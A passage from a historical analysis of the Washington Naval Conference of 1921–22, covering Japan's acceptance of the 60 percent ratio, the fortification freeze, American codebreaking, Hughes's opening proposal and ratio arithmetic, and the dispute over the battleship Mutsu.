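| Eight-four | 12 | Four battlecruisers not yet begun |
| Freeze | 1, or 2 with the Mutsu | Everything else |

Both intermediate options would have let Japan finish every ship it had started or collected material for. Only a freeze would have required Japan to scrap hulls, and Japanese leaders did not expect cuts that deep. Kato had told the press before the conference that the figure of sixteen ships could be reduced by international agreement.

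By the eve of the conference the navy had decided that it could accept any of these outcomes, and even give up most of the program, as long as it kept seven-tenths of the American strength in capital ships. Maurer concludes that Japan's position depended on what the United States decided to build. Under a fixed ratio of 70 percent, Japan needed about 433,000 tons of new ships to match the 618,000 tons the Americans had under construction, and it had less than 290,000 building. The shortfall equaled three or four more giant ships. If the Americans scrapped the ships they were building, Japan could scrap its own without falling further behind.

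The British Admiralty's forecast for 1924–25 gives a rough estimate of what each side could expect without a treaty. The forecast included 27 American ships, 12 of them new ships of over 40,000 tons, and 16 Japanese ships, eight of them new and over that size. The table shows Japanese strength as a share of American strength, by number of ships.

| | Japan finishes its eight largest ships | Japan finishes none of them |
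|---|---|---|
| United States finishes its twelve | 16 to 27, or 59% | 8 to 27, or 30% |
| United States finishes none of them | 16 to 15, or 107% | 8 to 15, or 53% |

Even if Japan finished all eight of its ships, it would have had 70 percent of the American number only if the United States finished no more than seven of its twelve. That was possible, since these were the ships Congress was least likely to pay for. But a Japanese government that counted on it would have been risking a third of its budget on a vote in Congress. If Japan had run out of money first, its fleet would have been less than a third the size of the American one.

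John Ferris, writing in the US National Security Agency's series *United States Cryptologic History*, believes that Japan's relative strength would have fallen dramatically if building had continued. By the Admiralty's figures, that would have happened only if Japan failed to finish its ships or the Americans ordered more after 1924. Kato evidently thought at least one of these was likely. He could not be sure of the first American program, let alone a second, but he still preferred not to race.

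### Kato's decision and the quarrel in the delegation

Hara had chosen Kato to lead the delegation because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy. In late July 1921 a special naval committee on arms limitation sent Kato a resolution declaring that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 percent of American strength. Kato ignored it to stay free to negotiate.

Kato arrived in Washington without knowing what the Americans would propose. *史料紹介コーナー* (2011), an archive note from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, quotes a telegram he sent to the navy's vice-minister just before the opening, reporting that the American government was still keeping its proposal secret. When Hughes then offered Japan 60 percent, a figure his experts had based on the existing fleets, Kato was "dumbfounded", in Asada's account. He decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan, but his delegation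 kept asking for 70 percent through the weeks of bargaining that followed.

Kato thought that avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy was the essence of national defense. He had concluded from the First World War that future wars would be long and depend on industry and trade, so no amount of armament would be enough without a strong economy. He believed Japan should keep a peacetime force that fitted its means, and he argued to his officers that the treaty would help the nation's finances.

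His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to him, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that American industry could produce a great fleet once a war began, so the United States could manage with a modest navy in peacetime but Japan could not. Japan's only hope, in his view, was to win a decisive battle early with the ships it already had. He also believed that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so 70 percent was already a concession. He saw the American plan as an unequal treaty dictated by two powers acting together.

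Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo and Kato Kanji, the officer who most wanted to refuse the deal, both accepted that the United States could outbuild Japan. Their agreement on this point is useful evidence about American leverage. Kato Kanji's argument for a large peacetime navy was stronger about the opening months of a war than about the years before it. Such a navy would have helped Japan win an early battle only if the Americans had not built a larger one in those years, and only a treaty could stop them from doing so.

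When argument failed, Kato Kanji went behind his chief's back and ordered a telegraph officer to send the Naval General Staff a dissenting message drafted by his ally, Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa. The message had little effect. The minister had already opened a separate channel to his vice-minister, Ide Kenji, through which he obtained the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Togo Heihachiro, the victor of Tsushima. The minister told Tokyo that British and American coercion was a fantasy.

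On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, Kato Kanji wept and shouted that "war with America starts now." Asada thinks the agreement passed because of Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo's authority, but that relying on it also left the agreement weak, since he had imposed it on a navy that normally worked by consensus. Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and a revised defense policy described a clash with the United States as inevitable sooner or later.

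### A lower ratio in exchange for weaker bases

In exchange for giving up the ten points, Kato asked the United States and Britain to stop fortifying their forward positions. He thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam would matter more in a Pacific war than the exact ratio, and he regarded the dispute over ratios as hairsplitting. His request led to Article XIX of the treaty, the freeze on bases described earlier.

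The Philippines lay so far from Hawaii that the United States could defend them only with a powerful fleet, and a fleet that strong could also defeat Japan in its own waters. Japan could easily seize the islands unless they were strongly defended, but strong defenses would also make them a place where an American fleet could refuel and repair within reach of Japan. Theodore Roosevelt wrote in 1904 that the United States should either build a strong naval base there or give up the islands, but it had done neither by 1921. Japan's 1918 war plan was to first capture the American base on Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, and then fight a decisive battle against the relief fleet in the western Pacific.

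A freeze on bases made that plan easier to carry out, which reduced what Japan lost by accepting 60 percent (L in the earlier model). It is impossible to say exactly how many ships the freeze was worth. If the voyage without a prepared base had reduced the American fleet's effective strength by a seventh, 60 percent would have served Japan as well as 70 percent against a fleet that arrived intact. Naval planners on both sides expected losses and breakdowns on the way, though they had no experience of such a voyage in wartime.

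Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway, so he was trading fortifications that would probably never exist for tonnage that Japan might have built. Japan might have had part of what it gained without the treaty, but Kato could not rely on Congress to neglect Guam forever, and the treaty gave him a firmer promise. The National Interest judges that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Kato Kanji and his followers continued to treat the treaty as a humiliation, which suggests that they valued the ratio partly as a measure of Japan's standing.

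### What the American codebreakers knew

Without Kato's knowledge, an office in New York under Herbert Yardley, a former military intelligence officer, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, which gave Hughes an advantage in these talks. The State Department and the US Army jointly funded the office. According to the Army, Yardley's staff broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the delegations within a few months. HistoryNet reports that Yardley and his colleagues knew little Japanese and relied on a missionary to put the texts into English.

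The most valuable of these messages contained Tokyo's instructions of late November 1921, about two weeks after Hughes's speech, which set out the lowest ratio Japan would accept if it could not get 70 percent. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 percent with much less fear that the Japanese would leave the conference. British codebreakers also read Japan's main codes, but they could intercept only telegrams that passed through London or Europe, and Tokyo sent the decisive instructions straight to Washington.

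HistoryNet credits this knowledge with driving Japan down from 70 to 60 percent of American tonnage, a difference it equates to three battleships. That is too many by the treaty's figures. Ten percent of the American limit of 525,000 tons was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. That tonnage would equal three battleships only if each displaced about 17,500 tons, and no navy was still building battleships that small.

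The dates also limit what the codebreakers can have achieved. Hughes demanded 60 percent on 12 November, before Tokyo sent the instructions, and by Asada's account Kato privately decided at once that Japan would have to accept. The willingness to give way therefore existed before Hughes read the telegram. In the terms of the earlier model, he learned from it roughly how large a concession Japan would make to avoid a race, but it did not make Japan more afraid of one.

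Ferris accepts that the intelligence helped the American negotiators but thinks Japan might have ended up at 60 percent without it. Britain and the United States both insisted on that figure and were in a strong position. The New York Times had also guessed how far Japan would go, so a reader of the American press could have reached the same view as Hughes, though with less confidence.

That confidence may have mattered in December, when a deadlock over the ratio could have broken up the conference. Without the telegrams, Hughes might have split the difference at 65 percent to save his plan. Japan would then have gained about 26,000 tons, or three-quarters of a battleship. The codebreakers probably affected the ratio by no more than that. Their work cannot explain why Japan agreed to give up fourteen ships of its program. Kato based that decision on American wealth, Japan's finances and his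 wish to avoid a war.

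## Hughes's opening proposal of 12 November 1921

The proposal that surprised Kato Tomosaburo had taken shape only that autumn. On 20 October, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and two admirals submitted draft plans for limiting the fleets, and Roosevelt recorded Harding's instructions for the opening the same day. The plans departed from the advice of the Navy's General Board, which wanted any agreement to let the United States finish the 1916 program.

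### From naval needs to existing strength

The State Department had asked the General Board how far the United States could safely limit its navy. William Braisted, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the Board wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. If Britain and Japan renewed their alliance, it wanted a fleet equal to theirs combined. Its tonnage limits were about double those in the final treaty, which implies roughly a million tons of capital ships for the United States.

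The Navy could have reached a million tons only by finishing much of the 1916 program. Its completed capital ships, including those too old for the line of battle, totaled about 728,000 tons. The fifteen unfinished ships would have added 618,000 tons.

Roosevelt later complained that the Board had started from "naval needs" and produced "not a limitation of armaments for the United States but an increase." According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, which quotes the remark, Roosevelt then turned to Admiral William Pratt, whom he considered the Navy's ablest statesman, and they decided to base the limits on the strength each navy already had.

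A plan based on needs would have been hard to negotiate because each navy could justify a different figure, whereas existing strength was easier to check. The General Board thought Japan should have half the American tonnage, while the Japanese navy thought it needed 70 percent. Both figures came from serious planning for the same war, so neither side could have shown that the other had miscalculated.

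In a paper for the conference, Roosevelt named Japan as the most likely enemy and said the United States should be the last nation to propose limits on new weapons. He, Harding and Hughes agreed that disarmament was impossible and that they could hope only to limit or reduce navies.

Roosevelt, Pratt and Admiral Robert Coontz, the Chief of Naval Operations, drew up three versions of the plan. The first version set the submarine limit for the United States and Britain at 90,000 tons, and the other two versions set it at 85,000. The Navy Department recommended the first version, and Hughes used its figures for the three main powers.

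### The alternatives to stopping at once

Thomas Buckley, also in Goldstein and Maurer, describes five courses that Harding's administration could have taken. The most ambitious was to finish the 1916 ships, match any further foreign building and fortify the Pacific islands. Buckley cites an estimate that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their programs, their capital-ship tonnages in 1928 would have been in the ratio 10:11:9. The United States would have paid for a naval race and still been slightly behind Britain.

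A cheaper option was to finish the 1916 ships without building new bases or supporting vessels. Harding could then have called a conference in about 1926 with a finished fleet to trade. Buckley grants that this might have strengthened the American position, but he thinks few people would have supported building an expensive fleet only to scrap it. The earlier worked example gives another reason to trade sooner, since an owner has little to gain by giving up a nearly finished ship.

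Harding could also have stopped building without a treaty. This would have saved money but left Britain and Japan free to continue, and Lloyd George had learned in 1919 and 1920 that a rival might not follow such an example. The Senate would never have approved the fourth course, which was to join the Anglo-Japanese alliance and divide Asia into spheres of influence. Buckley concludes that the best remaining choice was to give up the ships in return for limits on the other fleets and an end to the alliance.

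His comparison shows why Harding's advisers might have preferred to trade the ships even if they doubted that Congress would finish them. Halting construction without getting anything in return would have wasted whatever bargaining value the ships had. The comparison is a historian's reconstruction, however, and does not prove that the advisers weighed all five courses.

### Keeping the plan secret

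Few people knew what Hughes would say on 12 November, and Kato had failed to find out. Hughes's fellow delegates were Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, and Senators Lodge and Oscar Underwood. Underwood led the Democrats in the Senate, where he and Lodge could later help get a treaty approved.

The secrecy gave foreign governments no time to agree on a counterproposal. It also weakened the admirals, who might have organized against the plan. Ernest May writes in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that the naval officers at the conference were unprepared for both the proposal and its instant popularity, and could do little about either.

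### The speech and the written plan

Hughes began with the order of the agenda. Some people wanted to settle the disputes over China and the Pacific before discussing weapons, and others wanted the reverse. He proposed that committees work on both but that the conference start on armaments immediately.

Hughes then recalled the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. Both had discussed limits on armaments and ended with resolutions calling for further study. He said the time for such resolutions had passed. In the text that Harding and Hughes published, he argued that regulating the competition would not work because "one program inevitably leads to another", and that the only adequate solution was "to end it now."

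His plan rested on four principles:

1. The powers would abandon every capital-ship program, including ships they had only planned.
2. They would also scrap some of their older ships.
3. The limits would take account of each navy's existing strength.
4. Capital-ship tonnage would be the measure of that strength, with smaller warships in proportion.

Hughes applied these principles to the United States first, then to Britain and Japan. The table lists the losses he proposed, with unfinished ships counted at their completed size.

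| Power | New ships to abandon | Their tonnage | Older ships to scrap | Their tonnage | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |
| All three | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 |

Japan would also give up the eight ships it had planned but not started. The Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) counted 66 ships for scrapping, four fewer than in the table. The difference may be the four British battlecruisers, which had been ordered but not started.

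The written plan listed by name the fifty ships the three navies would keep: 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. The United States would scrap all ships older than the Delaware and the North Dakota, Britain all those older than the King George V class, and Japan all those older than the Settsu.

The replacement limits were 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, slightly below those in the final treaty. The plan also proposed limits in the same 5:5:3 proportion for smaller warships:

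| Type | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, destroyers and flotilla leaders | 450,000 tons | 450,000 tons | 270,000 tons |
| Submarines | 90,000 tons | 90,000 tons | 54,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 tons | 80,000 tons | 48,000 tons |

Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because governments could easily adapt commercial ones. He left the French and Italian capital-ship limits for later.

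Several rules would have made cheating harder. A navy could not make hulls, engines or guns for a replacement ship before it could authorize that ship, which would have stopped it from stockpiling parts during the building holiday. It would have had to tell the other powers the new ship's displacement and the dates it laid down and finished the ship. No power could buy warships abroad or sell its own for use in another navy, which would have stopped a government from placing ships with a friendly country.

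### Calculating the ratio

Hughes explained the ratio in a telegram he sent about a week after the opening (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). He wrote that the United States had taken each fleet as it stood and added credit for the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than selecting a ratio for Japan. A half-built ship would count as half a ship of her size.

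Tonnages from the proposal and the treaty allow a rough reconstruction of the calculation. The 18 ships the United States would keep displaced 500,650 tons, and the 15 older ones displaced 227,740. The unfinished ships were about a third complete, so they add about 206,000 tons, bringing the American total to about 934,000.

Britain's 22 retained ships came to about 580,000 tons and its 19 older ones to about 411,000, for a total of about 992,000 tons. This total excludes the four battlecruisers because the yards had barely started on them. It is slightly too high because Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships.

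Japan's ten retained ships, including the Settsu but not the Mutsu, displaced about 288,000 tons, and its ten older ships about 160,000. The Mutsu, which was complete or nearly so, adds 34,000. Four more ships were under construction and would have averaged about 42,500 tons each. If we assume they were 40 percent complete, they add 68,000 tons. The two ships Japan had not yet laid down add nothing. Japan's total is about 550,000 tons.

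These totals give a ratio of 10:10.6:5.9 for the United States, Britain and Japan, close to the 10:10:6 that Hughes offered. The next table uses the same order and shows how the ratio changes depending on which ships are counted. Its last column leaves out the older ships that Hughes wanted to scrap.

| Ships counted | With older ships | Without older ships |
|---|---|---|
| Completed ships only | 10:13.6:6.2 | 10:11.6:5.8 |
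| Completed ships plus work done on unfinished ones | 10:10.6:5.9 | 10:8.2:5.5 |
| All ships under construction or on order, as if finished | 10:8.6:5.5 | 10:6.7:5.2 |
| The same, plus Japan's eight planned ships | 10:8.6:8.0 | 10:6.7:8.2 |

The credit for unfinished ships mattered most between the United States and Britain. If the conference had counted only completed ships, Britain could have claimed a fleet 36 percent larger than the American one. The 206,000 tons of partly built American ships removed most of that lead and made the two fleets look equal. This is good evidence that the 1916 program affected the terms, because without it the United States could not have justified equality on the basis of existing strength.

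Hughes's rule still left Britain better off than if the Americans had finished their ships and Britain had finished only the four battlecruisers. Buckley's estimate for 1928 is more favorable to Britain because a British government that stayed in the race would have ordered more than four.

The choice made less difference to Japan as long as the count included only ships it had started or ordered material for. Its share was between 5.5 and 6.2 with the older ships included. But if Japan had also built its eight planned ships, it would have reached about eight-tenths of the American tonnage. Its largest concession was therefore to give up these planned ships, assuming it could ever have paid for them.

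Hughes told his ambassador that the true ratio was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that he had offered 10:6 to be "very liberal." The calculation supports him only weakly. Japan's share is much closer to six with the older ships included and about 5.5 without them. But excluding them also lowers Britain's share to 8.2, so on these figures Hughes could not have used the same count to defend both equality with Britain and his claim of generosity to Japan.

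The result also depends on how much work Japan had done. If its four hulls were 30 percent complete, its share would be 5.7 with the older ships and 5.3 without them. At 50 percent, it would be 6.1 or 5.8. A government that wanted a better ratio could therefore accept the principle and argue about how much credit it should get for particular ships, as Japan soon did over the Mutsu.

### Why the offer was hard to refuse

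Hughes proposed that the United States give up more than any other country. American ships made up 45 percent of the total tonnage to be scrapped under his plan, and 57 percent of the tonnage of new ships to be scrapped. He announced these losses before asking Britain or Japan for anything, which made it difficult for either to say that the Americans wanted others to disarm in their place.

The comparison made the American offer look larger than it was. When Hughes calculated existing strength, he counted only the completed part of each unfinished ship, but when he described the American sacrifice, he counted the whole ship. If he had used the same method for both, the losses would have been about 434,000 tons for the United States, 411,000 for Britain and 262,000 for Japan. At that ratio of 10:9.5:6, each navy would have scrapped existing tonnage roughly in proportion to its permitted strength.

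Counting whole ships was still reasonable from the British and Japanese point of view. They feared the fleet the Americans might have by 1925, and the plan removed all 618,000 tons of it.

Giving up the older ships was a smaller sacrifice than their tonnage implied. An American naval critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), pointed out that over half the tonnage condemned by the final treaty was too old, slow or weak for a modern battle. He wrote that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of nearly all their own old battleships. In Hughes's original plan, older ships made up 43 percent of the tonnage to be scrapped, including 70 percent of Britain's share but only 27 percent of America's.

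The public setting put further pressure on the delegates. Nearly all members of Congress attended and had some of the best seats in the hall. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, a study of American press coverage, describes how they cheered Hughes and then shouted for the other delegations to reply before he could end the session. The delegation heads had to speak at once about a plan they had just heard. A shocked British delegate told the journalist Ida Tarbell that such things were not done.

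Raza writes that the delegates wanted to win over American voters and use public pressure to help them with the Senate, which had refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. Raza adds that they hoped voters abroad would press their own governments to accept the proposal. The next day's newspapers repeatedly called the speech a bombshell, and most presented it as a triumph of plain American diplomacy over European secrecy.

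The proposal had a few critics. *The Independent* asked why Hughes had avoided limits on aircraft, which it considered a stronger weapon than the battleship. It suspected that he had started with battleships because they were obsolete and everyone would readily give them up. *The Toiler*, a Communist weekly, was the only paper in Raza's sample to mention that the plan would put shipyard workers out of a job.

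Publicity adds a term to the earlier model of a rival's decision. If C is the political cost of refusing a popular offer, the rival does better to accept when

p × H + C > L

In the worked example, a rival that saw a 30 percent chance of completion would refuse the limit by a margin of 2. It would accept if it stood to lose more than 2 in support at home or goodwill abroad by refusing publicly. A government that made its offer in public could therefore win a limit with a weaker threat.

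### The replies of 15 November

The delegations gave their formal answers at the second public session, three days after the speech. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, accepted the capital-ship ratio on condition that Britain stayed supreme in European waters. Douglas reports that the British also wanted to remain free to build cruisers and other smaller warships, which they needed to protect trade across a large empire. Balfour thought the submarine limit was too high and suggested banning the largest submarines.

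Kato accepted the American plan in principle but indicated that Japan would want changes to fit its circumstances. He soon told the press that Japan thought it fair, because of its geographical position, to have slightly more than 60 percent of the tonnage of each of the other two navies, and that it might want near equality in purely defensive ships.

Newspapers made the British and Japanese replies sound more favorable than they were. Roosevelt was uneasy after the session because he knew reporters had read too much into the speeches. Both governments had accepted a general rule but not every limit in the plan.

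In response to Kato's statement, Hughes told his ambassador to do his utmost to keep Japan from insisting on a higher ratio. He wrote that the only alternatives were competition in building or "stopping where we are." He argued that if Japan claimed more tonnage on the basis of national needs, the powers would return to competitive building and Japan would in effect have rejected the whole proposal. Hughes was consistent on this point, because he and Roosevelt had already refused to let their own General Board set limits by American needs.

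### The threat to build and the effect of publicity

In the speech, Hughes said that continued construction would lead to new rival ships and that the race would last as long as countries were able to continue it. He did not specifically say that the United States would finish its ships if the talks failed, but Britain and Japan already knew that it could continue longest. The telegram to Tokyo stated the choice more directly, though it too made no promise about what Congress would do.

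Buckley thinks the administration turned a weakness into an asset, because Hughes gained concessions by offering to give up a program that neither Congress nor the public wanted to continue. The cheering on 12 November partly supports this view. Foreign delegates could see that members of Congress were delighted to give up the ships, so they had reason to doubt that Congress would vote hundreds of millions of dollars to finish them. But a foreign refusal might have changed Congress's mind, as Harding expected.

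Britain and Japan had both considered a naval limit before the conference, so the surprise and publicity of Hughes's proposal do not explain why they wanted one. Kato accepted because of American wealth and Japanese finances, not the reaction in the hall.

The way Hughes made the offer probably had more effect on how quickly the other powers replied and where the bargaining started. In a normal negotiation, Britain could have proposed counting only completed ships, and Japan could have asked for 70 percent before anyone named a lower figure. After the speech, each had to ask for exceptions to a popular American plan. Publicity also put limited pressure on delegates once they discussed details. Only seven of the conference's 59 official sessions were open to large numbers of reporters, so delegates could refuse requests without a public audience during much of the bargaining.

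The unfinished American ships affected the terms more than the publicity did. Without them, Hughes could have announced a building holiday just as dramatically, but a rule based on existing strength would have left Britain well ahead. He would also have had no new ships to give up in exchange for the seven that Japan was building. Publicity helped him get quick agreement in principle, but the main American contribution to the bargain was the 1916 program.

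## The dispute over the battleship Mutsu

Hughes's plan let each navy keep its newest completed ships but required it to scrap unfinished ones, with credit for the work already done on them. Most ships were clearly either finished or unfinished, but the Mutsu was a borderline case, and Japan and the United States argued over her for a month. The settlement let the American, British and Japanese navies have a total of five battleships that Hughes had meant to rule out.

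The dispute was mainly about whether Japan could keep the Mutsu, one of its two most powerful battleships, which it would lose if she counted as unfinished. The amount of credit at stake was small. The Mutsu displaced about 34,000 tons, so even if 5 percent of the work remained, Japan's credit would have fallen by only 1,700 tons out of roughly 550,000.

### Whether the ship was finished

Hughes listed the Mutsu as launched, which meant only that her hull was afloat. The American battleship Washington had been afloat since September but was still about 30 percent unfinished.

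Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had commissioned the Mutsu, not just launched her, according to a cable of 19 November in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* dates her commissioning to 24 October, 19 days before Hughes's speech. She joined the 1st Battleship Division on 1 December.

These dates are good evidence that she was in service, but weaker evidence that the yard had finished its work by 12 November. A navy decides when to commission a ship, and Japan had known since the summer that a conference on naval limits was coming. On 19 December, the Hokitika Guardian's *Washington Conference* (1921) still described her as under construction, though the reporter may have been following Hughes's list. The Mutsu was probably complete, or within weeks of completion, when Hughes spoke.

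Kato Tomosaburo also had a political reason to keep the Mutsu. He told Balfour that Japanese schoolchildren's savings had paid for the ship. The children can hardly have paid for all of it, since the Diet funded the navy's building program, but scrapping the ship would still have looked like throwing away their gift. Takahashi's new government was vulnerable at home. According to the Hokitika Guardian, some members of the upper house wanted to bring it down over Japan's loss of prestige, but observers thought the lower house could not defeat it now that Japan was keeping the Mutsu.

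### From the experts' quarrel to Kato's terms

Gamble writes that the British delegation knew by 16 November that Japan did not intend to scrap the Mutsu. Naval experts from the three countries first argued over how to measure existing strength. The Americans counted dreadnoughts, the modern type of battleship, and gave partial credit for those under construction. Kato Kanji's staff objected to counting ships that could not yet fight and to excluding older battleships, and they disputed the American completion figures. The Americans raised their estimate of Japan's strength from 49 to about 58 percent of their own, but they would not go to 70. Hughes's offer of 60 percent was only slightly above the revised estimate.

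On 28 November Admiral Ernle Chatfield, a naval adviser to the British delegation, predicted that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the Americans would ask for two more Maryland-class battleships and Britain would get permission to design and build two ships of 35,000 tons. The three governments agreed to almost exactly this two and a half weeks later.

By the end of November the talks were deadlocked. Balfour called on Kato on 1 December and warned him that if Japan caused the conference to fail, the United States would surely begin a large building program that would leave Japan worse off. Balfour was using the American threat to build, although Britain had as much reason to fear it as Japan did. Kato did not dispute the warning. He said he personally favored limits but needed help to keep the lower ratio from looking like surrender. He asked for a freeze on Pacific fortifications and for Japan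 to keep the Mutsu. He said the ship was already serving with the fleet; she had joined her division that same day.

Balfour took these terms to Hughes, who said that letting Japan keep the ship "would make a bad hole in the American proposal." Hughes added, and Balfour agreed, that the United States also had several ships close to completion, so an exception for Japan became a reason for an American one.

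The Committee of Imperial Defence in London advised Balfour to let Japan keep the Mutsu if Britain and the United States each got two new ships in return. Britain would gain the most relative strength, and building the ships would reduce unemployment in the shipbuilding districts on the Clyde and the Tyne.

On 2 December Hughes told Kato that the United States would accept the freeze on fortifications only if Japan accepted the capital-ship ratio and the Four-Power Treaty. The following week Tokyo accepted the ratio. According to a dispatch of 14 December in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, the acceptance was unconditional, but Kato also made an earnest plea for the Mutsu. By then Japan had given up its claim to 70 percent, and Hughes could be flexible about one ship.

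### The talks of 12–15 December

Hughes, Balfour and Kato met privately to settle the matter, with Maurice Hankey taking notes for the British. The naval history website Navy General Board draws on his notes. At the first meeting, on 12 December, they began to compare their fleets by counting ships designed after Jutland. Hughes said that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would have to build too.

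The next day Hughes proposed that the United States finish the Colorado and the Washington. Balfour replied that Britain had nothing comparable. He said that even the Hood was a pre-Jutland design that naval constructors had altered as far as they could. He asked to build two ships of the G3 type, which the British put at 45,000 tons each, and offered to scrap four older battleships of about 23,000 tons each.

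Kato had no instructions on this but said he was willing to risk agreeing. Navy General Board infers that Japan wanted the Mutsu for use against the United States, not Britain. This is plausible, but Kato may simply have welcomed any arrangement that saved the ship. Hughes refused because two ships of that size would upset the balance between the British and American fleets.

On 14 December Hughes said that if Britain insisted on the larger ships, it should also give up a battlecruiser, and he suggested the Tiger. Balfour then made a point that Chatfield had given him, that the American method of calculating displacement included fuel and water while the British method did not. A ship of 35,000 tons by the British method would be about 37,000 tons by the American one, so using the British definition would let designers add about 2,000 tons of protection.

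Hughes was unmoved at first. According to Gamble, he accepted the British definition on the morning of 15 December and asked Balfour to give up the larger ships because they violated the spirit of the agreement. Balfour did so. Navy General Board places Balfour's concession on the previous evening. The final treaty's definition of displacement gave Britain what it had asked for on this point.

Chatfield was still dissatisfied because he thought a navy could evade a limit on tonnage more easily than a limit on the number of ships. A foreign attaché could count battleships but would struggle to tell whether one displaced 35,000 tons or 37,000.

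### The exchange of ships

The table compares Hughes's opening plan with the agreement of 15 December, using Gamble's tonnages for the settlement. The first tonnage column is calculated from the changes he reports. The last column includes the Hood as a post-Jutland ship, as the negotiators usually did.

| Navy | Ships added | Older ships given up | Tonnage under the opening plan | Tonnage after the exchange | Post-Jutland ships, before and after |
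|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu | Settsu | 299,700 | 313,300 | 1 → 2 |
| United States | Colorado, West Virginia | North Dakota, Delaware | 500,650 | 525,850 | 1 → 3 |
| Britain | Nelson, Rodney | King George V, Ajax, Centurion, Erin | 604,450 | 578,050 | 1 → 3 |

The December agreement named the Washington instead of the West Virginia, but the two ships had the same displacement. The final treaty replaced the Erin with the Thunderer among the British ships to be scrapped after the new ones were finished. It also lowered the British fleet's starting tonnage to 580,450.

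Japan's tonnage hardly changed relative to that of the United States, going from 59.9 percent of the American total to 59.6 percent. If Japan had kept the Mutsu in place of the Settsu and the United States had received nothing, the figure would have been 62.6 percent. Britain's lead over the United States fell from about 21 percent to 10 percent, so on tonnage alone Britain did worst.

Counting modern ships gives almost the opposite result. In a statement reported in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes said that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable, because Japan would have two of the latest ships. The settlement restored the American and British advantage by giving each of them three. Under Hughes's opening plan, Japan would have scrapped the Mutsu and each navy would have had one of the newest ships. After keeping her, Japan had only two-thirds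 as many as each rival.

Keeping the Mutsu in exchange for allowing the United States and Britain extra ships was a poor trade if Kato wanted to maximize Japan's relative strength in modern battleships. It made more sense if he needed something to show for accepting the 60 percent ratio. The extra ships also threatened Japan less once the United States had agreed not to fortify Guam or the Philippines.

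The exception for the 34,000-ton Mutsu also raised Hughes's proposed long-term limits by 25,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 15,000 tons for Japan, a total of 65,000 tons.

One exception led to several because the powers had agreed on a ratio between their fleets, so each addition to one fleet gave the other two a claim to more. If they had agreed only on a list of ships to scrap, they could have removed the Mutsu from it and left the rest unchanged.

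### Why Britain designed new ships

The United States could match the Mutsu by finishing ships it had already launched. Britain had no unfinished hulls because it had only just ordered the G3s. It would have to start any new ship from a design, and the G3 design was too big for the limit Hughes wanted.

This helped the Admiralty, which had opposed the ten-year building holiday from the start. Its officials worried that armor and gun factories would close during a decade without orders. They estimated that restoring armor production would cost about £30 million, with subsidies of £5–6 million a year. Under Hughes's replacement schedule, Britain would also have to start fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, and Beatty said its yards could not build that many at once.

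The cabinet still wanted a ten-year holiday in capital-ship construction. On 10 December Curzon sent Balfour a cable, apparently drafted by Churchill, which insisted that the halt be absolute and suggested that British and American admirals were working together to frustrate their governments. Beatty denied the charge. Balfour answered that Japan's refusal to give up the Mutsu "destroys 10 year holiday at least in its original form." The Japanese demand had given the British delegation a reason to ask for ships that its naval advisers already wanted.

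The Admiralty had told the delegation that 45,000 tons was the minimum for a ship with enough speed, range and protection against modern shells, torpedoes and aircraft. It calculated that a well-protected ship of 35,000 tons could carry only nine 15-inch guns. The designers eventually managed to fit nine 16-inch guns on the Nelson and the Rodney, but these ships were much slower than the G3s would have been.

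Two 45,000-ton ships would also have reduced the number of capital ships Britain could have later. They would have used up 90,000 of its 525,000 tons, leaving room for only twelve more ships of 35,000 tons. Britain would then have had fourteen capital ships to the Americans' fifteen, unless it built some smaller ones.

Navy General Board attributes Hughes's success to his knowledge that Britain could not realistically afford another arms race and that the United States could continue its program. Britain's finances were weak, but Balfour's position with his cabinet was probably just as important. Ministers who had demanded an absolute building holiday five days earlier were unlikely to risk the conference for an extra 10,000 tons per ship. Balfour had also won two new ships and a more favorable definition of displacement.

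Some members of Parliament wanted to delay even the smaller ships. Hansard (1922) records that in May a member asked whether the government could reconsider them the following year, since it planned to spend only £127,040 on each in the current year. Austen Chamberlain replied that Britain had accepted the original American plan on condition that the other powers did so without qualification, but that Japan had then insisted on keeping the Mutsu.

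In October 1922, according to reports in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, American naval experts said Britain's two new ships would give the Royal Navy a decided "edge" for years. Britain had weakened its bargaining position in 1919 by halting construction after the war, but it had also avoided building ships that would soon have been out of date. When the dispute over the Mutsu reopened the question of new ships, Britain could use everything its constructors had learned since Jutland.

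### Why the United States scrapped the Washington

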